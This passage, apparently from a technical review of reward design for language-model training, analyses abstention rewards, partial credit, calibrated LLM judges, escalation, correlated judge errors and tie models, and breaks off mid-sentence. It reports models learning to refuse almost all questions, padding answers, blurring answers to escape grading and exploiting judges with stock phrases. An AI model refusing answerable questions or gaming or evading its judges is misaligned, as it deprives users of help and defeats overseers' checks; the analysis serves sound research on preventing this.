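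When the other answers in a group are all wrong, an abstention reward *a* of −0.9 encourages abstention as strongly as a reward of 0, because the division removes the size of the gap. The size of *a* matters only in groups that contain all three outcomes. A model that knows some facts well and others not at all produces few such groups, so the effect depends mostly on whether *a* is higher than the reward for a wrong answer, and little on how much higher.

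Small credits can do more damage when the model has not yet learned its task. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in several steps, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When training started from a general-purpose model, adding a reward of 0.05 for refusing led it to refuse 99.9% of questions. The same model trained without that reward got 49.3% right. It could have learned to earn much more than 0.05 per question, but refusing was easier to learn than searching.

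Models first trained on 5,000 worked examples did not collapse. With a refusal reward of 0.2, they refused 23.9% of questions and got 48.8% right. A reward of 0.8 raised refusals only to 44.1%.

Their alternative estimates the model's success rate *p* on each question before this training and gives a reward of 1 − *p*ᵞ for refusing, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. The reward also falls when the model refuses more often than expected. Without that adjustment, γ = 0.2 favours answering when the success rate is above about 25%, so courage mainly means a lower threshold for answering. With this reward, the practised model got 52.9% right, refused 19.2%, and was right on 66.2% of the questions it answered, up from 64.9% with the fixed reward of 0.2. Training from the general-purpose model no longer collapsed, with 24.6% refusals and 45.9% right. The adjustment for excess refusals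 may explain much of that change, because it makes refusing less attractive as refusals become more common.

Another approach is to train one model on several stated thresholds, so that users can choose how cautious it should be. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues tried this with a 14-billion-parameter model in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). At a stated threshold τ, a right answer earned a reward of 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0. Control models saw the same thresholds in their prompts but were always rewarded using a threshold of 0.75.

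Tying the reward to the stated threshold had no established benefit. The average score was 0.036 higher than in the control, but the 99% interval for the difference ran from −0.022 to 0.084, and one of the three training seeds scored lower than the control. When the stated threshold rose from 0.65 to 0.85, coverage on TriviaQA fell by 2.0 percentage points with the tied reward and by 2.2 points with the fixed reward.

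Terven and colleagues had left out the division by the standard deviation, so that cannot be the cause here. They point out instead that if every answer in a group is an attempt, raising τ subtracts the same amount from every reward, and subtracting the group's average cancels the change. The model therefore learns about the threshold only from groups that include abstentions. Each run also used just 504 questions, which may be too few to teach a skill this subtle.

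### Silence on questions the model can answer

A penalty for errors can make a model stop answering questions it knows. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this happens. Let *a* now be the probability that the model answers, and *v* the logarithm of the odds *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). Developers usually add a KL penalty to the reward, which discourages the model from drifting away from its original behaviour. Training then pushes *v* in proportion to

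*a*(1 − *a*) × [*p* − (1 − *p*)λ − β(*v* − *v*₀)].

The first two terms in the brackets are the expected score from answering with an error penalty of λ. The last term pulls the model back towards its original value, *v*₀, with strength β. The factor in front multiplies both, and is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The reward for answering well and the pull back to its old behaviour therefore have little effect on a model that has almost stopped answering.

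The model can also stop answering questions it could answer correctly, because all questions share the same weights and losses on hard questions lower its tendency to answer easy ones. Che and colleagues prove that if the model could adjust this tendency separately for each question, it would end up close to Chow's rule. With shared weights, if answering everything loses points on average, the model can gradually stop answering altogether. Its average reward meanwhile rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

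They reproduced this in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a training mixture designed so that answering everything would lose points. On 500 test questions that the model could answer well, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, the median stayed at 1.000. All three seeds gave the same result.

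In a single run, a model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps. It answered almost nothing for about 6,000 more steps, then recovered on most of the questions it knew the answers to, but few developers would wait that long. The setup made collapse easier to observe because the model had to choose between an answer token and a refusal token before writing anything else. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in free text.

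Their analysis also covers GRPO. While answers are rare, the threshold for answering is 50% whatever the penalty, as with the lone guess among abstentions. Once answers are more common than about one per group, the designed penalty sets the threshold. With a penalty of 4.5 the intended threshold is 82%, so a question the model would get right 70% of the time falls between the two thresholds. Training encourages answers to that question when they are rare and discourages them when they are common. The model therefore settles at an answer rate on the order of one in *n*, where *n* is the number of responses in a group, so the developer's choice of group size in effect sets the model's caution.

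Wei and colleagues' models did not collapse. Che and colleagues suggest that answering may not have been a losing strategy, on average, on the questions used to train those models. Wei and colleagues also used a penalty of 1, for which the intended threshold is only 50%.

Rewarding "I don't know" without penalizing it on answerable questions also causes needless refusals. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of answerable questions and questions with missing or contradictory information. "I don't know" earned credit on unanswerable questions. On answerable ones, a right answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored 0, and "I don't know" received a penalty, whose size they varied.

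| Penalty for "I don't know" on answerable questions | Answerable: right | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

Without the penalty, the model refused over a third of the answerable questions and got fewer right than before training. The penalty fixed most of this but also eliminated some correct refusals. Under the penalty, a wrong answer to an answerable question scores higher than "I don't know", so a model that recognises a question as answerable should guess even if it has no idea. "I don't know" then means that the model judges the question unanswerable, rather than that the model doesn't know the answer.

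A prompt can have a similar effect without any training. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025; revised 2026) tested three models on logic problems whose conclusions were either true or false. Adding "Unknown" as a third option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. Adding it to four-option multiple-choice questions had little effect. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" produced nearly as many abstentions, and one model wrote that it was using the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

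Ling and colleagues asked the models the questions they had abstained on again, this time without the option to abstain, and the models got about 66% right. They conclude that the models can answer these questions but deny it. That seems too strong in general, since guessing alone would get 50%, and a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would get about 67%. If the prompt had stated a confidence target of 75%, abstaining on a question with a 66% chance of success would have been right.

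"Unknown" is also ambiguous because in logic it often means that the premises neither prove nor refute the conclusion. The models' explanations for abstaining nearly always cited the question rather than their own ability. Some models may therefore have been wrongly answering that the premises didn't settle the conclusion, rather than admitting ignorance. An overseer who offers credit for "Unknown" should specify whether it means that the premises are insufficient or that the model doesn't know the answer.

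### Deciding after training

If abstention is hard to train, a developer can leave it out of the training reward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained models only for accuracy, then withheld answers that a separate confidence estimator scored too low. Their best all-round estimator was a probe that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. The developer can change the cut-off score without retraining.

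At equal coverage, this method had a lower error rate than the ternary reward in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower. The advantage came from one reasoning model, where the gap was about 5 points. The two methods had almost the same error rate on the other two models.

They also worked out why training with the ternary reward had looked better than withholding some of the original model's answers. The original model got about 84% of the questions on which the trained models abstained wrong, and a good confidence estimator applied to the original model was just as good at choosing when to abstain. The remaining advantage came from better answers. Training with the ternary reward had therefore improved the models' knowledge or recall, but it had added little awareness of their own ignorance beyond what an outside estimator could detect.

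Terven and colleagues reached a similar result by training a separate selector to judge the original model's answers. Compared with a filter based on the model's own confidence, the selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second dataset, not used in its training, it scored slightly worse than always abstaining. A separate selector can also be overconfident, and it needs recalibrating when the questions change.

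Che and colleagues propose that the model answer every question in training and state its confidence, which is graded with a Brier score. The overseer applies the threshold only after training. The Brier score alone would be a bad reward because it rewards predictable failure. A model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 1 − 0.21 = 0.79 if it reports its confidence honestly, but it gets a perfect 1 if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0%. Adding a bonus of more than 1 for a right answer removes this incentive. With a bonus of 2, the honest attempt has an expected score of 0.6 + 0.79 = 1.39, while the deliberate failure still gets 1.

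This reward raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 43% to 69% and its coverage from 47% to about 80% on the same kind of mixture that had led the earlier models to stop answering. The researchers measured the model's confidence with a probe, so it is unclear whether a model would learn to state its confidence equally well in words. The method also needs an answer key during training. For unsettled cases, the Brier score has the problems that arise whenever the truth comes out only sometimes.

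### Credit for incomplete work

A rubric divides a task into parts and gives points for each. Scoring a program by the share of tests it passes is similar. Partial credit of this kind is most useful when complete success is rare. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no solution, and the model learns nothing from those groups if only complete solutions earn points. Partial credit ranks the failed attempts, which helps if the higher-scoring ones are closer to a solution.

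The ranking misleads when there is a cheaper way to collect the points. Suppose a model can write special cases for common inputs, which always pass 60% of the tests but never all of them. It can also attempt a general algorithm, which passes every test with probability *p* and otherwise passes 20%. The attempt earns *p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds 0.6 only when *p* is above 0.5. If only complete solutions earned credit, the attempt would be better at any *p* above zero. For a shortcut that earns *c* and a failed attempt that earns *f*, the attempt pays when

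*p* > (*c* − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*).

Cutting all partial scores to a tenth lowers the threshold in this example from 50% to about 4%. Under GRPO, this protects the general algorithm only in groups where some attempt succeeds. In the other groups, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the reduction, so training favours the shortcut as much as before. The search models that learned to refuse for 0.05 points show that a small, easy reward can strongly influence a model that rarely succeeds.

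Liang, Zhai and Kang gave their model partial credit for incomplete work. On an unanswerable question, it earned 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if it correctly explained what was missing. A small verifier model compared the explanation with a reference. The next table shows how often models gave each part of this response on unanswerable test questions.

| Model | "I don't know" | With a correct explanation | Share of admissions explained correctly |
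|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 8.5% | 13% |
| Worked examples only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 71% |
| Worked examples, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 55.1% | 81% |

With reinforcement learning alone, the model learned to earn the easy 0.3 and little else. The same reward worked much better after training on worked examples, because the model could already produce good explanations and so sometimes earned the full point. Even then, most of the improvement did not come from the extra 0.7 for explanations, since the model still explained 78% of its admissions correctly without that reward.

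Padding a response can also earn points without progress. A reward for the share of supported claims is a rubric with one item per claim. The factuality experiments showed that models can satisfy it by adding true but irrelevant facts.

The same question arises for a certificate that has the right form but fails its check. In the earlier example, a model scores 0.6 for calling a program "correct", whether or not it is, and 1 for calling it "buggy" with a counterexample on which the program really fails. If an invalid counterexample scores 0, an honest attempt to find a bug in a buggy program scores better on average than answering "correct" only when the model's success rate is above 60%. Giving 0.3 for an invalid counterexample lowers this threshold to 43%, so a weaker model can start learning to find bugs. But every counterexample to a correct program is invalid, so the credit also halves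 what the model loses by a false accusation, from 0.6 to 0.3. If the credit exceeds 0.6, the model scores best by calling every program buggy.

Whether to give partial credit for an answer in the right form depends on how much work that form requires. Any input of the correct type is a well-formed counterexample, so giving credit for one that fails rewards almost no effort. But when a formal proof has one unproved lemma, a proof assistant can check everything else, so credit for the checked steps rewards real work unless the lemma just restates the theorem.

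## Judges that decline to judge

When the evidence does not settle a case, the overseer can decline to give a verdict, but it needs a way to identify doubtful verdicts. In selective prediction, a judge gives each case a verdict and a confidence score, and the overseer accepts the verdict only if the score reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of verdicts the overseer accepts, and risk is the error rate among them.

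Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 cases right. Two of its 50 most confident verdicts are wrong, as are 6 of the next 30 and 12 of the last 20. Accepting only the top 50 gives 50% coverage and a risk of 4%. Accepting the top 80 gives a risk of 10%, and accepting everything gives 20%. Plotting risk against coverage for every threshold produces the risk-coverage curve. If the confidence score were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at 20%, and abstaining would reduce coverage without reducing risk.

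### From a threshold to a guarantee

To set the threshold, the overseer needs a calibration set of cases whose correct verdicts it knows. A threshold can have a low observed error rate by luck, so choosing the lowest threshold with an acceptable observed rate is less safe than using the observed errors to compute an upper bound on the true rate. The Clopper–Pearson bound, from 1934, is the highest true error rate that would give at least a 5% chance of seeing so few errors. If 10 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, the bound is about 16%. Even if the judge makes no errors, it needs 59 accepted verdicts to bring the bound below 5%.

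In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) applied this idea to LLM judges that choose the better of two responses. Their procedure starts at the strictest threshold and lowers it until the bound reaches the allowed rate of disagreement with human raters. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, they aimed for 85% agreement with a 90% chance of success. The procedure met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Setting GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate alone met it in only 54%.

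The judges were overconfident, so Jung and colleagues also changed how they calculated confidence. They prompted the judge up to five times, each time with a different set of example preferences, and averaged the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4 on one set of chatbot responses, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.22 to about 0.10.

A judge that can estimate its own confidence can also pass doubtful cases to a stronger judge. Jung and colleagues arranged three models from cheapest to most expensive, each with its own confidence threshold. With a target of 80% agreement, the three models together decided 77.6% of cases, agreed with people on 80.2% of those, and cost about a fifth as much as having GPT-4 judge everything. GPT-4 alone agreed with people 77.8% of the time. Human raters agreed with one another less often on cases where the models abstained (82%, against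 90% on the others), so some of those cases were probably too close for even a stronger judge to settle.

### Searching before abstaining

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) extended the method to factual questions, which a judge must grade without an answer key. The judge first decides from memory whether an answer is true or false. Its uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities it gives the two verdicts, which is zero when one verdict has all the probability and highest at 50-50. If the entropy is below a first threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. The second verdict stands if its entropy is below a second threshold. If not, the judge abstains and flags the case for human review. The experiments did not include that review.

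Badshah and colleagues took 2,000 questions from each of four collections and split them randomly 100 times, using half for calibration and half for testing. For each split, they ran both steps on every calibration case, tried every pair of thresholds, and kept the pair that decided the most cases while the upper bound stayed within the allowed risk. The table shows coverage for an 8-billion-parameter model that judges its own answers.

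| Questions | Judge alone, 20% risk | With search, 20% risk | With search, 5% risk | With search, 20% risk, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 12% | 93% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 0% | 30% |

Across all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set, the average error rate stayed within the allowed risk. But a 20% risk means up to one in five accepted verdicts is wrong, and at a 5% risk this judge declines nearly everything.

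The last column corrects for the search over thresholds. The bound is valid for a pair of thresholds chosen in advance, but picking the best of many pairs favours those that did well by chance. The correction divides the allowed chance of failure by the number of pairs tried, which cuts coverage on NQ-Open from 82% to 5%. Badshah and colleagues consider this far too strict, because neighbouring pairs accept almost the same cases, and they leave the correction out of their main results. Good test results therefore support the headline coverage figures, but the full proof does not apply to them.

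The search results also account for less of the increase in coverage than they appear to in the table. On HotpotQA, giving the judge the second prompt without any search results raised coverage from 5% to 57%. Adding the results raised it by only another 17 percentage points.

Coverage also depends on how the calibration answers are labeled. Badshah and colleagues labeled them by having another language model compare each answer with a reference answer. When they used exact string matching instead, a 14-billion-parameter judge's coverage on NQ-Open at 15% risk fell from 56% to zero. String matching marks a correct answer wrong if its wording differs from the reference, so a judge that rightly accepts the answer appears to have made an error.

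### A guarantee that training can break

These guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. Badshah and colleagues state that changing the task, answering model or judge requires recalibration. When a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the answers instead, even after recalibration the same judge could decide only 48% of PopQA questions at 20% risk, down from 100%.

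Smaller changes did less harm. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later and got considerably different pages, but the old thresholds still kept errors within the limit. Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from some chatbots and tested on responses from others, and still met their target in more than 90% of runs.

However, neither the search engine nor the chatbots were adapting to the judge, whereas training makes a model produce more of whatever the judge accepts. Suppose 1% of calibration answers open with a phrase that makes the judge confidently approve anything. If the judge decides every case, these answers add at most one percentage point to its error rate. If training then spreads the phrase to every answer, the judge approves them all, and its error rate becomes the share of answers that are wrong.

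The survey by Gupta and Joshi describes an LLM judge that tended to approve responses beginning with generic reasoning phrases. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". A confidence threshold cannot prevent this if the judge assigns high confidence to its wrong verdicts.

Judges can also become less reliable without any such trick. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, perhaps because a stronger model's mistakes look more like correct work. When a weak judge graded medical answers during training, the undeserved share of newly awarded rubric credits rose from 39% to 65%, a trend that did not appear with a stronger judge.

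The survey recommends measuring a judge's errors on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training. The overseer would need to recalibrate a threshold more often than that for its guarantee to hold. Each recalibration needs newly labelled cases, and these experiments mostly used 500 to 1,000.

### What dropped cases teach

Even a valid guarantee covers only the judge's verdicts. It does not stop a graded system from gaining when the judge abstains.

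Suppose a system answers ten questions, five with a 0.9 chance of being right and five with a 0.3 chance. If the overseer judges all ten, the system's expected average score is 0.6. If the system makes the five weaker answers too vague to judge and the overseer leaves them out of the average, the expected score is 0.9. The overseer has made no mistakes, but the score has risen while the expected number of clear, correct answers has fallen from 6 to 4.5.

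When questions vary more in difficulty, blurring some of them gives the system a reason to blur others. A system with chances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 averages 0.6, so it gains by blurring the last two. The average of the remaining questions is then 0.8, so it gains by blurring the 0.7 question too and ends up answering only its best question clearly.

The overseer can limit this by requiring a minimum coverage. If at least eight of the ten questions in the first example must be clear enough to settle, the system can make only two unclear and averages at most 0.675. The overseer could also score each unsettled answer 0.3 or less instead of dropping it, which removes the gain in this example. Both remedies also penalise a system whose honest work is hard to check.

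Masking an answer in GRPO is equivalent to dropping a question. For example, a group of eight answers might have three right, four wrong and one unsettled. The advantages below omit division by the standard deviation.

| Treatment of the unsettled answer | Group average | Unsettled answer | Each right answer | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked and left out of the average | 0.429 | 0 | +0.571 | −0.429 |
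| Masked but counted as 0 in the average | 0.375 | 0 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Scored 0 | 0.375 | −0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Scored 0.5 | 0.4375 | +0.0625 | +0.5625 | −0.4375 |
| Scored 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

As in the earlier group of four, masking helps an answer that would otherwise have counted as wrong, even though it looks neutral. Here it removes a push of −0.375. Half credit helps slightly more, because it gives the unsettled answer a positive push.

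The first two rows differ in whether the masked answer still counts as a zero in the average, which is easy to overlook in code. If it does, the advantages of the seven settled answers add up to +0.375 instead of zero. Training then mildly discourages ambiguity by making settled answers as a whole slightly more likely at the expense of unsettled ones, even though the unsettled answer itself receives no update.

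An overseer who refuses to abstain might flip a coin when the evidence doesn't settle a verdict. If a fraction *q* of answers is unsettled regardless of their content, the coin gives the wrong reward to *q*/2 of the right answers and *q*/2 of the wrong ones. By a formula in Gupta and Joshi's survey, the average learning signal shrinks to 1 − *q*/2 − *q*/2 = 1 − *q* of its full strength. Masking the unsettled answers leaves the same average signal with less noise. But if the model can make its answers unsettled on purpose, the coin in effect gives those answers half credit.

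### Masking in practice

Answers are most often masked because they reach the length limit before giving a result. The overseer then has an answer key but no result to compare with it. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and academic partners, popularised masking these truncated answers. By default, a right answer scored 1 and a wrong or truncated one −1, so sound reasoning that ran too long was penalised as much as a mistake. Masking truncated answers raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 30% to 36%.

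The same recipe reached 38% after one other change, then 41% after adding a length penalty. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. Because the changes were cumulative, each gain may depend on the earlier changes. Still, the result suggests that a recipe that masks truncated answers can also benefit from discouraging them.

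Later work found that the benefit of masking depends on how tight the length limit is. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared masking with a penalty at four stages of training a 7-billion-parameter model. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, where 30% of answers were initially too long, masking clearly helped. The advantage shrank at 16,000 and had almost disappeared at 24,000. At 32,000, the penalty did better, with 71.4% against 70.2% on the 2024 AIME and 48.0% against 45.1% on a coding benchmark. The AIME difference could easily be noise, but the coding difference is larger. The penalised model's answers were also more concise.

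Other studies mostly fit this pattern. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques, found that masking helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens, but at 20,000 masking led models to write longer answers. *VL Norm* (2025) also found that masking produced the longest responses of the methods it compared, and suggests this happened because masked answers receive no penalty. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that reasoning model, the developers of Skywork-OR1 saw no benefit from masking at longer limits and left it out.

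In *PAEC* (2026), answers truncated at the 3,072-token limit could not reliably earn a positive reward. About a tenth of answers exceeded the limit at first, and the share fell as the model adapted.

When the length limit is very short, truncation mostly reflects the overseer's budget, so penalizing it punishes good work. Truncation more often reflects the model's failure to finish when the limit is generous. Masking truncated answers makes running out of space better for the model than being wrong, so we should expect longer answers. But these studies did not test whether models ran over the limit mainly on questions they would have got wrong, so they do not establish strategic ambiguity.

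An overseer can also give a doubtful verdict less weight instead of discarding it. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which a model learned without an answer key by treating the most common answer among its own attempts as correct. A second checker, whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time, improved results in all 15 comparisons when it adjusted the weight of each attempt's vote. Using the same checker to discard votes made results worse, apparently because it was too unreliable for that.

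### Why agreement is weak evidence

LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among several of them is weaker evidence than overseers often assume. If nine judges were each right 68% of the time, a unanimous verdict would almost never be wrong, provided their mistakes were independent.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges of whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the judges were unanimous on 319, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. If the judges had been independent, about 99.99% would have been right. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected from independent judges.

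A standard formula converts this overlap into an effective number of judges. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, their average is about as precise as that of

*n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent judges. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge, and on two other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

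Some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many questions on which people were divided. A judge that chose the minority reading counted as wrong, even if both readings were defensible. Such disagreements probably don't explain the whole result, because the effective number was also about two on a separate task, choosing the better of two responses.

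Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in newer models. Their main panel of ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, was worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark. Yet their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so by the formula they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

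The effective number measures how much independent information the votes contain. Combining six frontier judges with five small open models raised it to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. A simple majority may use the information in the votes poorly.

Low correlation does not prove that a panel is reliable either. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels in cases where judges with a strong position bias supported the dispreferred response. As they reversed more labels, the panel's votes appeared less correlated, and the effective number calculated from them rose from 3.4 to 6.0. But the majority became less accurate. The failure was artificial, but a developer looking only at the correlation would have thought the panel was improving.

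Correlated errors do not invalidate a calibrated threshold, because an overseer can use the calibration set to measure how often unanimous verdicts are wrong. Calibration would show that Kohli's panel could not get the risk below 5% on the main set, even if the overseer accepted only unanimous verdicts. An overseer who skipped this step and assumed the judges' errors were independent would trust the panel far too much. In training, however, a model can gain most from the errors that all the judges share, since neither a majority vote nor a unanimity rule will catch them.

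### The cost and reach of escalation

Escalation replaces an abstention with a verdict from a more expensive check. If a first check costs 1 unit, a second costs 20, and the first settles 80% of cases, the average cost is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units, a quarter of the cost of using the second check every time. The saving depends on how often the first judge is confident enough to decide. In experiments by Badshah and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter judge settled 45% of TriviaQA cases without a search at 20% risk, while a 4-billion-parameter judge settled only 9%. Computing the confidence score can also be expensive. With five prompts per judge and a target of 85% agreement, Jung and colleagues' method cost 2.8 times as much as getting a single GPT-4 verdict on every case.

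Like a random audit, escalation removes the reward for blurring if the second overseer correctly settles every case the first judge cannot. If each escalation also reduces the system's reward by *f*, an answer with chance *p* of being right has an expected reward of *p* when it is clear and *p* − (1 − *s*)*f* when it is blurred, where *s* is the chance that the first judge settles the blurred answer. Any such penalty therefore gives clear answers a higher expected reward than blurred ones.

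Such a fee need not discourage honest work that is hard to check. The long proof from the earlier example is 95% likely to be right, but the first judge can settle it only 30% of the time. With escalation, it earns 0.95 − 0.7*f* on average, which beats the short answer with a 40% chance of being right if *f* is below about 0.79.

However, the second overseer needs enough time to review the abstentions. If they go to a human reviewer who has time for only a few, the rest are effectively dropped, and blurring is rewarded again. The reviewer then has to choose which cases to check. Random audits with suitable weights keep the incentives right, but targeted checks can be more useful for training. Gupta and Joshi report that in another of the experiments on learning without an answer key, buying labels for 20% of the problems prevented training from collapsing when the method chose the problems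 deliberately, but not when it chose them at random.

Confidence-based escalation does not deter a system that can make the first judge confident and wrong. It may even make such deception more attractive relative to ambiguity, since only unclear answers go to the better overseer. The better overseer therefore also needs to check some of the verdicts the first judge was sure about.

It also matters which verdicts get a second check. TinyV sends an answer to a small language model only when a rule-based checker has rejected it. Gupta and Joshi report that this improved results by 2.6 to 2.8 points, because rule-based checkers reject many correct answers, and added 6% to the training time per step. But the second check can only turn rejections into acceptances, so a wrong answer gets two chances to pass. If the checker accepts 1% of wrong answers and the language model accepts 10% of those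 the checker rejects, 10.9% of wrong answers get through. The actual rate for TinyV is unknown.

Frequent reliable checks may be necessary once a model has found a weakness in its checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a flawed checker rewarded a particular phrase and a fully reliable one sometimes took its place. Using the reliable checker every tenth step was enough to overcome a mild flaw, though learning took longer. A severe flaw required the reliable checker every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept producing the phrase.

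## Ties in pairwise comparison

A judge that compares two answers can decline to choose by calling a tie. A tie often counts as half a win for each side, so unlike a dropped case, it changes ratings and training. The same label also covers both equally good answers and cases that the judge cannot settle.

### Models of wins and ties

The Bradley–Terry model uses comparisons to give each answer a positive strength. An answer with strength *a* beats one with strength *b* with probability *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*), so an answer with strength 4 beats one with strength 1 in 80% of comparisons. A reward model typically uses the logarithm of the strength as the reward, so the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two rewards.

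This model leaves no room for ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, describe two extensions. Rao and Kupper reasoned in 1967 that a judge cannot perceive very small differences and calls a tie when the difference falls below a threshold. With a tie parameter ν of at least 1, their probabilities are

first answer wins: *a* ÷ (*a* + ν*b*)
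second answer wins: *b* ÷ (*b* + ν*a*)
tie: (ν² − 1)*ab* ÷ [(*a* + ν*b*)(*b* + ν*a*)].

Davidson started in 1970 from the requirement that ties should not change the ratio of the two winning probabilities, which stays at *a* ÷ *b*. His model also makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the winning probabilities:

first answer wins: *a* ÷ [*a* + *b* + ν√(*ab*)]
second answer wins: *b* ÷ [*a* + *b* + ν√(*ab*)]
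tie: ν√(*ab*) ÷ [*a* + *b* + ν√(*ab*)].

The next table applies all three models to answers with strengths 4 and 1. The value of ν is 3 for Rao–Kupper and 2 for Davidson, chosen so that two equally strong answers tie half the time.

| Model | Stronger answer wins | Tie | Weaker answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 80% | none | 20% |
| Rao–Kupper | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| Davidson | 44% | 44% | 11% |

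A single tie parameter fits real data poorly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted these models to 1.37 million votes from Chatbot Arena, of which 20.4% were ties. With a single ν, both tie models had errors above 10% on ties. Letting ν vary between pairs of chatbots cut the errors by two orders of magnitude, so some pairs tie much more or less often than the gap in their strengths predicts. The highest-ranked chatbots kept stable positions across the models.

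### Dropping ties or splitting them

The plain Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, so a developer who fits it can drop them or count each one as half a win for both sides, as Chatbot Arena has done. The developer can also keep ties as a separate outcome and fit a model that allows for them. The two answers in the example have a true strength ratio of 4. The table shows the ratio that each method would estimate from a very large number of comparisons between them.

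| Treatment of ties | If Rao–Kupper is true | If Davidson is true |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| Half a win each | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Separate outcome, correct tie model | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Dropping ties is harmless if Davidson's model is true, because ties then don't affect the ratio of wins to losses. If the Rao–Kupper model is true, dropping ties exaggerates the stronger answer's advantage. Under either model, counting a tie as half a win for each answer makes the answers look closer in strength than they are.

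If raters pick at random whenever they see no difference, forcing them to choose has the same effect as counting each tie as half a win for each response. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) derives the resulting error for the Rao–Kupper model. With the model's tie parameter ν set to 3, very small reward gaps shrink by a quarter, and large ones shrink by at most 0.51 in absolute terms. Many comparisons in real preference data look close enough for this to matter. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help with a running routine, and both replies ask what kind of running or program the user wants.

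The order of the two answers stays the same, but the size of the gap between them also matters. If the gap is too small, the KL penalty outweighs it and training changes the model too little. Liu and colleagues propose a correction for the shrinkage in data without ties, but it requires a value for ν.

The developer cannot learn that value from forced choices, just as forced choices cannot show how many raters found both labels for a comment reasonable. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that if the data omit everyone who sees a tie, the remaining choices are compatible with any tie rate below 100%. The developer therefore has to offer a tie option to at least some raters or assume a tie rate.

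### Training on tied pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses changes in the model's own probabilities as rewards. If the model now gives answer A with probability π(A), and gave it with probability π₀(A) before training, the reward gap between A and B is

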